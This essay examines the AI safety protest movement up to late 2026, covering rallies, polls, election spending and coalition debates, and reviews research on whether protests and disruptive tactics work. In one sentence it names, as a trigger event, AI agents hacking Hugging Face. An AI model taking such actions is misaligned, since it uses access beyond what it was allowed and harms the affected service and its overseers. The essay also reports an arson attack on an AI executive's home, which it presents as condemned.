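Most people who were worried about AI then chose an inside strategy, taking jobs at laboratories, think tanks and government offices. This worked for a while. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 among the results. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Some of the bill's supporters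 concluded that moderation had gained them nothing and that they might as well ask for more.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in spring 2023, wants to halt work on artificial general intelligence until governments regulate it effectively. Its protests drew small crowds. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch, said this was because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office after deciding that a company could easily ignore a one-day protest.

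### New allies in 2026

On a Saturday in March 2026, Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The protesters asked chief executives to promise to pause if all their competitors did too.

A much broader group backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published the same month, which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions) and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The signatories also include both Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative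 research group. Signing a declaration takes little effort, but some signatories went on to do more. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations coordinate their policy work and test which messages move people to act.

In July more than 1,100 staff at the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". PauseAI's British volunteers organised an emergency protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of the volunteers, who had put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could wipe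 out humanity within two years. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Trump objected that a slowdown would help China.

Coxon's warning did not lead to large street protests. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference.

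The most ambitious protest so far came from people with more experience of organising. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August and called a national walkout for 20 October. They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules first. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists among its partners the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), National Nurses United and Public Citizen, a consumer group. Two days before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students in Boston planned to leave their classes to demand the same freeze.

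KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Activists rallied across about 50 cities and campuses in all. If each rally drew a similar crowd, about 1,200 people took part, though a large campus could easily have drawn more than an office in an industrial district of San Francisco.

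Irreplaceable had asked people to repeat the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, which followed more than two years of local campaigning. Irreplaceable was two months old, so the early turnout is weak evidence of how large the AI movement could become. But the organisers have so far copied the freeze's slogan without doing similar local campaigning.

### Five ingredients

Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written in June 2025 by a researcher at Social Change Lab, lists five things movements need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. AI safety had few of them at the time. People were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them, and existing protests, such as the 2023 Hollywood strikes, each dealt with a separate harm.

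Grievances about AI are now common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who thought it was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. This 22-point gap is already wider than the one Gallup found on the environment in 1997, although the questions were different. The parties are closer on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more over competing with China, which mattered more to Republicans, and over limiting environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats.

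Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better.

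The movement has also had trigger events, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They frightened people but did not cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The movement still has no leader as widely known as Greta Thunberg was among young climate protesters. Its most famous advocate is Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders can draw large crowds, but he is one of the most recognisable figures on the American left.

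By October 2026, unease about AI was widespread, there had been a run of alarming incidents, and an election was two weeks away, yet only about two dozen people turned up at OpenAI. Either Social Change Lab's list leaves something out or the grievances are weaker than the polls suggest. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, favours the second explanation, arguing that large majorities already want AI companies to be more careful but do not yet consider the subject extremely important. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still care much more about rent.

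### Money and votes in November

AI companies and their investors had expected to win the argument with money. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had promised it more than $100 million. Its goal was a single federal law on AI that would replace state laws. Its largest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The super PAC spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

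By mid-October the group was losing financial support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected. The investor Ron Conway said through an aide that he regretted donating. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs changed tactics as they met hostility from both parties.

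Groups that favour safety rules or campaign against the AI companies ended up spending more than the industry's side. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from these groups and $27.9 million from the industry's side. But the safety groups also had support from within the industry. Anthropic backed Public First, one of the main safety groups, and employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the effort. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Wiener, whose California bill Newsom had vetoed.

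Candidates also took up the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue, so it has reason to overstate the trend. Even by its account, most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption in Washington, and only some warned of AI's dangers.

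Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost, including the candidate in that race. All eleven candidates whom two of the anti-industry groups had targeted also lost. This is poor evidence that the groups' spending worked, because one of them, Tomorrow Together, had attacked Republicans in close races, and many of those Republicans would have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats.

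It is also unclear how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a voter can name an issue as a major factor and still choose the party they would have chosen without it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide many votes outside local contests. Hashim is not a sceptic about AI risk, and once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He still thinks the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong laws.

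The local contests are better evidence, because people voted directly on the issue rather than for a party. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, of which 40 went against the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also traces much of the election's AI politics to anger over data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happens, residents worried about water and electricity bills may slow AI development more than anyone who campaigned about extinction, or they may only move the construction elsewhere.

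### The case for a mass movement, and against it

Many AI safety researchers used to think that public attention would do more harm than good. They feared it would speed up the AI race, and this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Some have now changed their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the March rally. Wiblin works at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity MacAskill co-founded, which has mostly advised people to work on the problem full-time. In November he urged everyone else to talk to friends, post on social media and visit their representatives, and suggested that the public could together have more influence than the AI companies.

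Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues more bluntly for a broad coalition. McCoy expects Congress to pass something on AI whatever the safety researchers do, and to listen to the groups that turn up. Researchers will never match the industry's money, McCoy says, so they need allies with votes. McCoy would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and treat them as symptoms of the unchecked power that also makes catastrophe possible. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, similarly talks of taking "side roads" to the subject of extinction.

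Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that parents and residents will join a coalition to get child safety laws and bans on data centres, and that their demands could push catastrophic risk out of the final bill. He also believes that AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, says the two movements cannot agree even on facts such as how much water data centres use. An expert who stays quiet about exaggerated claims to keep an ally will be less credible when warning about biological weapons.

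The November advertisements bear out part of Leicht's fear, since candidates mostly brought up AI to talk about other issues. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group also ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Yet eight in ten Americans now say that keeping AI under human control is very important, about the same share as for protecting workers. People can consider something very important and still rank it below their other concerns. Together, the findings suggest that campaigners in a coalition can talk openly about losing control of AI, but that few people will join for that reason alone.

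The coalition might also turn Republicans away. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says the movement must avoid the polarisation of climate change "at all costs". garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, replies that a partisan who adopts a popular cause gains support without reducing support for the cause. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce criticism from Democrats, because the tariffs were unpopular. garrison also wants donors to fund groups on the right.

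The tariff example shows that partisan pressure can move a president, which matters a great deal if Trump alone could order a pause. It does not show what happens to Republican voters over several years. Environmental spending was at least as popular in 1990, and its popularity did not protect it. Tech Oversight already wants Democrats to treat the issue as theirs, and the partners in the October walkout came overwhelmingly from the left. The March declaration was more balanced politically.

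Violence is a more immediate danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media cheered. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman within weeks of hiring him, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper response to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the remark. Transformer argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to attacking executives. That is plausible, but a larger movement also has less control over who acts in its name.

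In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) thinks the debate matters less than the shortage of money. Gates calls grassroots groups "very underfunded", arguably more so than any other part of AI safety given how urgent their work is. The shortage makes them cautious, so they pass up chances to do something ambitious, and Gates wants donors to pay within weeks, not months. Gates has a stake in this funding as the founder of Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, and the groups mostly wrote their own descriptions for the post. Still, donors who spend so much on AI safety research could afford to test whether organisers do better with proper budgets. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, thinks the field's donors and researchers hold back because they rarely act without "absolute concrete proof" of success, but nobody can offer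 that proof for a movement this young.

### Effective altruists, AI companies and trust

Effective altruists started or paid for part of this effort but no longer make up most of it. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 80,000 Hours is itself an effective altruist organisation. Elmore worked at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group, before founding PauseAI US. The Future of Life Institute is a mixed case, since Tallinn co-founded it but its largest donation came from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin. Irreplaceable, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, the unions, the religious groups and the residents fighting data centres came from outside effective altruism.

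The public may not notice these distinctions. Transformer says it is very hard to separate people's view of AI safety from their view of effective altruism, and repeats a former Biden official's remark that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil". On the right, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the researchers whom conservatives accuse of censoring social media. It singles out METR as Anthropic's favourite evaluator of AI models. The comparison is mostly guilt by association, but the METR example shows how opponents can use a company's approval against the groups that are supposed to evaluate its models.

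Some insiders share the suspicion. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". De Simone complains that parts of the field still sort AI companies into good and bad ones, although all of them are in the same race. Anthropic's support for Public First helped elect politicians who want to regulate AI companies, including Anthropic. But a safety group that relies on Anthropic's money will have trouble persuading anyone that it would oppose the company when the two disagree.

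Sympathetic employees can help a campaign in ways that money can't. OpenAI's staff cost the other side $25 million by objecting to Brockman's donation, and no street protest has come close to matching that. Irreplaceable, which wants to take decisions about AI away from "big tech CEOs", also relies on insiders to show that the danger is real. It quotes Altman, Amodei and the researcher Evan Hubinger above its call to walk out. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% while working at Anthropic.

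## What protest and disruption achieve, as measured across movements

Researchers have measured some effects of protest by comparing places with larger and smaller rallies, tracking opinion polls through many waves of protest, and running experiments on how people react to peaceful, disruptive and violent tactics. These studies give a better idea of how much a typical protest adds than the history of any one movement can, but nearly all of them concern protests far larger than any about AI.

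### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

A county where thousands rally against taxes would probably have voted against the government anyway, so the effect of the rally itself is hard to measure. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. It held its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, and estimates of total turnout range from 440,000 to 810,000. To isolate the rallies' effect, they compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it didn't, a method Hungerman and Moorthy later applied to Earth Day.

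Madestam and his co-authors counted a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day, which gave them 588 rainy counties and 2,170 dry ones. They also adjusted for how often it rains in each county in April. The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008, which suggests that the weather was close to random.

The calculation has two steps. On average 0.16% of a county's people attended a rally, and rain lowered that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. Rain on the day of the rally also lowered the Republican vote in the 2010 elections for Congress by 1.04% of the county's population, according to the figures that Dickens (2025) collects in *Do Protests Work?*, a review of such studies. Dividing the missing votes by the missing protesters gives

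1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7

Republican votes for each additional protester. The published figure, which avoids the rounding, is 12.6.

This division is valid only if rain affected the vote just by keeping people at home. But local newspapers in rainy areas also printed about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20% to 25%, and a wet rally is probably less inspiring for those who attend. The calculation attributes all of this to the missing protesters. At 12.6 votes each, 440,000 protesters would have produced 5.5 million votes, about an eighth of the total for Republican House candidates in 2010, which is hard to believe. The plain comparison of rainy and dry counties does not depend on how rain affected the vote, and it still suggests that good weather for the rally added about one vote for every hundred residents, a large effect for one afternoon.

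The rallies seem to have worked mainly by helping people to organise. Counties that stayed dry for the 2009 rallies had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the next year, and their rallies in April 2010 were roughly twice as large. Other researchers who interviewed activists had found that many local groups were started by people who first met at a rally. Madestam and colleagues also found that members of Congress voted more conservatively if their districts had been dry. This effect did not fade as members received polls and letters, as it should have if they had treated the crowds only as news about public opinion. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no other date produced as large an overall effect.

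### Conflicting results from the Women's March

The Women's March of 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, drew more than three million people. In *Did the Women's March Work?*, an early draft, Pinckney (2019) treats it as a best case, because if protest can change elections at all, this march should have. He found that rain kept people away from the march, and that places with bigger marches swung further towards the Democrats in the 2018 congressional elections.

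In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) estimated that a thousand more marchers in a county led to about 3,000 more votes in 2018 for candidates who were women or from ethnic minorities, regardless of party. White women received most of these votes. Rain did not predict turnout at the march, so the estimate relies on how far the temperature was from normal, which an algorithm chose from 50 measures of the weather.

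Two studies of the same day disagree about whether rain kept people at home, which is troubling. With 50 measures to choose from, one may fit by chance, although Larreboure and González checked that the same temperature measure from earlier years did not predict where people marched in 2017. A third study, Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, casts doubt on the idea that the marches themselves got women elected. It compares places nearer to and farther from a march. Near the marches, more conservative women entered Republican primaries, but this did not lead to election wins. Democratic women ran and won whether or not there had been a march nearby.

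The rain method has also given a positive result outside the United States. When the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round of France's 2002 presidential election, huge crowds demonstrated against him. Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, found that larger protests reduced both his vote and abstention, partly because they made voting for him less socially acceptable.

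In another case, the rainfall method failed. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rain to study the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and concluded that they had helped the Democrats. But when they tested nine other periods, rain in six of them also predicted the vote, including a fortnight that began almost a month before the protests. Dickens therefore left this study out when he combined the evidence. From the Tea Party and Women's March studies, he estimated that if an extra 1% of the population protests, the vote share of the side they favour rises by about 12 percentage points. When he assumed that two similar studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

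Dickens is still 90% confident that protests work in some circumstances. He discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. His confidence seems reasonable for such a modest claim. But an average of two studies is a poor basis for predicting how much a new protest would achieve, and one of those studies depends on an algorithm's choice of weather variables.

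### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be unusually effective. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) instead starts from a database of nearly every American protest from January 2017 to May 2022, about 110,000 events. It examines the 14 sudden surges in protest for which suitable survey data existed. All 14 were for liberal causes, and they included the women's marches, the 2019 climate strike, marches for gun control and the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020.

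Gethin and Pons measured public reactions using tweets, Google searches, and a monthly Gallup survey on the country's most important problems. For views on policy, they used a yearly survey and another that interviewed almost 500,000 people between July 2019 and January 2021. They compared answers before and after each wave of protests began, and then between counties that had protests and counties that did not. The before-and-after comparison can pick up effects that spread through national news, but it also picks up the effects of whatever set off the protests. Comparing counties largely removes that problem but misses the national effects.

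Protests drew attention only briefly. The number of tweets about the protesters' issue jumped on the first day and returned to normal after about ten days. The share of people who called the issue one of the country's most important problems rose for a few months. When organisers had planned the protest in advance and no shocking event had set it off, the rise was much smaller and lasted only a month. Views on policy hardly changed, and Gethin and Pons could rule out a change of more than one percentage point in counties with protests.

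The exception was the wave of protests after Floyd's death. Across the country, liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 percentage points, and the share of people intending to vote for Trump fell by 2 or 3 points. But the differences between counties with and without protests were smaller and did not hold up in every check, so the killing and the news coverage of it may have caused most of the change. The first Women's March was bigger and changed very little, so the size of the protests does not explain the shift.

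In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons added official election results and records of what politicians did. They again found minimal effects for every wave except Black Lives Matter, which they now credit with raising support for the Democrats and prompting more legislative activity on race. They suggest that protests that break the rules achieve more than orderly ones. They may be right, but one success in fourteen waves is too little evidence, especially since it followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

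These results are hard to reconcile with the studies that found large electoral effects from the Women's March. Publication bias may explain some of the difference. An economist who finds no link between the weather on the day of a march and later outcomes may never write the paper, whereas Gethin and Pons reported every wave that met their criteria. Protesters may also have done different things afterwards. Tea Party members set up local groups, while Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests form quickly on social media and have no stable leadership. According to Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized*, cities where Black Lives Matter protests were large, sustained and rooted in organisations were more likely to adopt police reforms, such as bans on no-knock raids. This is weaker evidence than the rain studies, because those cities probably had more sympathetic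 councils to begin with, but it also suggests that protests achieve more when people stay organised.

### The 3.5% rule

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved all of its stated goals within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. According to Commons Library, an online collection for activists, their explanation is that far more people will join a peaceful campaign than take up arms, and that soldiers and police are less willing to attack a crowd that may include their own relatives.

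Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. In the United States today, that is about 12 million people, roughly three times the turnout for the first Women's March. Extinction Rebellion built part of its strategy on the number. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, a sympathetic critique of the group, treats this as a misuse of the findings.

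The main problem is that every campaign in the data wanted to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers, officials and business leaders stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them that the regime is finished. An elected government can usually refuse a demand for a new law and stay in office until the next election. It can also agree and then pass something weak, as the House of Representatives did with the nuclear freeze.

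Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population had joined it at its peak, and most of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks that organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers and usually develop before them. A crowd that large is partly a sign that a movement has already won over much of the country. People who try to reach 3.5% by advertising a single day of protest might therefore get the crowd without the support that made earlier crowds powerful.

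Even the finding about dictatorships may hold only for a particular period. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examined mass movements and transitions to democracy from 1900 to 2019, allowing the effect of a movement to change from year to year. It found that mass movements made a transition more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, most strongly in the late 1990s, but had no detectable effect before or after. It also cites Chenoweth's figures, in which the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. Changes in where people protested, what kind of movements they formed or how harshly governments responded did not explain the pattern. An average over the twentieth century is therefore a poor guide to how well the same tactics would work now, even against the kind of government Chenoweth and Stephan studied.

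### Violence and radical flanks

Most of the evidence suggests that violence loses support. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied the riots that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Using rain as a natural experiment, much as the Tea Party study did, he estimated that the riots lowered the Democrats' share of the white vote by 5.6 percentage points in the places they affected. According to Pinckney, Wasow thinks this may have won Richard Nixon the presidency. Wasow also found that counties near peaceful civil rights protests moved towards the Democrats, though he had no natural experiment for that finding. Gethin and Pons likewise report that recent American protests generally caused no backlash unless they turned violent.

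The 1992 riot in Los Angeles was an exception. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that local voters became more willing to support spending on public schools afterwards. Black residents and white liberals there may have read the riot as a protest against injustice, while white voters across the country in 1968 mostly saw disorder. Violence can therefore win over people who already sympathise and repel those who do not, and a movement that needs a national majority depends on how the second group reacts.

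*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Protesters who blocked roads or damaged property won less support than those who marched peacefully, because readers found it harder to identify with them. The dilemma is that extreme tactics also attract the most publicity.

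Willer and Feinberg, with Brent Simpson, later found that these tactics can increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what people read about a more radical group. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

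A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab polled 1,415 people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to increase their support for Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the survey had no unaffected comparison group because almost everyone in Britain had heard of the protests. A critic commenting on the EA Forum post *Protest movements* warned that before-and-after surveys are very prone to bias, because people may give the answers they think the researchers want.

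The experiments and the survey measured support for moderate groups, not changes in law. Their results also depend on people being able to tell the groups apart. Readers in an experiment get a clear description of each group, whereas newspaper readers may know only that some climate activists blocked a road. For this reason, an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home is more likely to discredit PauseAI than to make it look moderate. In an earlier experiment, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that when antiracist protesters attacked white nationalists, support for the antiracists fell and support for the white nationalists rose.

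### What two dozen people can expect

The AI protests of 2023 to 2026 have been too small and too few for anyone to measure their effects with these methods. Madestam and his colleagues studied rallies in 542 counties with an average of 815 people each, while activists held the October 2026 walkout in about 50 places, and about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office. Most American protests are small too. Pinckney cites a representative sample with an average of 61 participants, compared with almost 7,000 at a typical Women's March event. So nearly all the evidence that protest changes votes comes from events that were much larger than most.

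Even at the highest estimate, the Tea Party's 12.6 votes per protester, two dozen people would bring in only about 300 votes, and the rate is probably lower for a crowd too small to get newspaper coverage or start a local group. Dickens also points out that all the protests in the American studies had aims within the range of normal politics. A group with more radical aims may be more likely to provoke a backlash.

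Even a protest that changes votes might not change policy if its demand is technical. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, and opponents of Le Pen could vote for Jacques Chirac, but a voter who thinks AI companies should have to pass a particular safety test before training a larger model cannot express that by choosing a party.

Small groups may do better by trying to influence officials directly. Pinckney cites an experiment in which Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave found that politicians were persuaded most by a protest's size and by agreement among the protesters. A group of 25 cannot do much about its size, but it can arrive with a single written demand that every member supports. If the ten days of attention that Gethin and Pons measured are typical, the group should also have a bill drafted or a meeting with officials scheduled before the protest.

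Protests may also do better against a single project than against a national policy. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites a study of several hundred local campaigns against fossil fuel projects. The review is by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest and so has an interest in the answer. Success rates in the study range from 18% for campaigns against oil and gas extraction to 39% for those against pipelines, although the pipeline figure includes projects that were only suspended or lost major investors. Some of the projects would have failed without any opposition, and the study does not show how many, so the rates are upper limits on what the campaigns achieved.

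AI campaigners could collect better evidence themselves. If organisers have volunteers in 50 cities but can afford a proper campaign in only 25, they could choose the 25 by lottery and poll residents of all 50 before and after. With so few cities they would detect only a large effect, but they would not have to rely on rain to vary protest turnout at random.

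## What the cases share, where they differ and how well they fit AI

Studies of protest follow its effects for a few years, but many movements needed decades to change an institution. Comparing whole movements covers that longer period, though much less precisely. The dates below run from a movement's first organised demand to the first major change in law, policy or institutions in its favour, which the movement did not necessarily cause.

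| Case | First organised demand | First major change | Years between | Main allies | Main opponents | Trigger event | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | About 1645, London meetings | 1662, royal charter | 17 | Courtiers, wealthy gentlemen | University Aristotelians | Return of Charles II, 1660 | Yes |
| Votes for women, US | 1848 | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 72 | Temperance women, farmers, unions | Liquor trade, southern legislators | None, though the First World War may have helped | Yes, but most Black women in the South waited until 1965 |
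| Equal Rights Amendment | 1923 | None (Congress approved it in 1972) | – | Feminists, later unions | Unions at first, then Schlafly's movement | None | Too few states ratified in time |
| Laws on violence against women | Early 1970s | 1994, US act | About 20 | International bodies | Defenders of traditional family roles | None | Mostly, but Russia and Turkey cut back |
| US pollution laws | 1957, Long Island lawsuit | 1970, Clean Air Act | 13 | Politicians of both parties | Carmakers, chemical companies | Oil spill and river fire, 1969 | Mostly, but support became partisan |
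| CFC limits | 1974 | 1978, US aerosol ban | 4 | Atmospheric scientists, later DuPont | DuPont until 1986, European producers | Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes, and governments tightened them |
| US climate policy | 1988 | 2022, Inflation Reduction Act | 34 | Democrats, renewable energy firms | Fossil fuel firms, Republicans | Hot summer of 1988 | No, Republicans repealed much of it in 2025 |
| Civilian control of atomic energy | 1945 | 1946, civilian commission | 1 | Senator McMahon | The military | Hiroshima | Yes, but the arms race went on |
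| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | 1987, missile treaty | 7 | Churches, Democrats | Reagan administration | None | The treaty ended in 2019 |
| Kazakh test site | 1989 | 1991, closure | 2 | Doctors, miners | Soviet military | Radioactive leak, 1989 | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | About 1985 | 1999, halt to approvals | 14 | Farmers, consumer groups, churches | Biotechnology firms, US government | Mad cow disease, 1996 | Approvals resumed, but farmers grow few GM crops |
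| German nuclear power | 1975 | 2000, first phase-out deal | 25 | Greens, later Social Democrats | Power companies, centre-right parties | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Delayed in 2010, restored in 2011 |
| Bioethics | 1969 | 1974, federal commission | 5 | Foundations, Congress | Doctors | Tuskegee scandal, 1972 | Yes |
| Free-market economics | 1947 | 1979, Thatcher's election | 32 | Businesses, rich donors | Keynesian economists | Economic crises of the 1970s | Largely |
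| AI safety | 2023 | 2023, Biden's executive order | Under 1 | Scientists, later unions and religious groups | Some AI companies, Trump administration | ChatGPT, 2022 | No, Trump cancelled it |

The median gap is 14 years, leaving out AI and the Equal Rights Amendment. The dates involve some judgement. The wait for American suffragists falls from 72 years to 21 if Wyoming Territory's 1869 law counts as the first major change, and the wait for the campaign against CFCs rises from four years to 13 if only the treaty counts. People tend to remember campaigns that won, so the typical campaign probably waits longer or fails.

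The quickest changes mostly depended on one authority. Congress could create a civilian atomic commission by itself, and the Soviet government could stop testing at its own site. Campaigns took longest when they had to win over many legislatures, as the suffragists did, or threatened a large industry's main business, as climate campaigners did.

Quick gains were often easier to undo. Trump could cancel Biden's order on AI with a signature, whereas repealing the Nineteenth Amendment would require three-quarters of the states to ratify a new amendment. The closure of the Kazakh test site was quick and permanent, but Kazakhstan became independent a few months later and did not want to resume the tests.

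Trigger events often helped people who had already organised. Protesters occupied the Wyhl reactor site 11 years before Chernobyl, and the Hastings Center was three years old when the Tuskegee scandal broke. Experts Harrison consulted about the GM protests thought building organisations before a trigger event was the most important thing organisers could do.

### Harrison's survey of restrained technologies

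In 2023 Harrison surveyed cases in which people had held back a technology, to see whether AI protests had any useful precedents. Harrison judged how close each precedent was by the technology's drivers and by people's motives for restraint. The drivers are who develops the technology, its commercial, military and intellectual value, and how much the public would lose without it. On motives, Harrison considered whether people feared present or future harm, whether they feared a catastrophe, and whether some event had already shown what the technology could do.

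By this standard, electricity is a poor guide to whether people can restrain AI, even if AI becomes just as useful. Electricity began with individual experimenters such as Benjamin Franklin, whereas a few very rich companies are building advanced AI while their governments compete. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, are also a poor guide because they were defending their own livelihoods, while most PauseAI protesters fear a future catastrophe.

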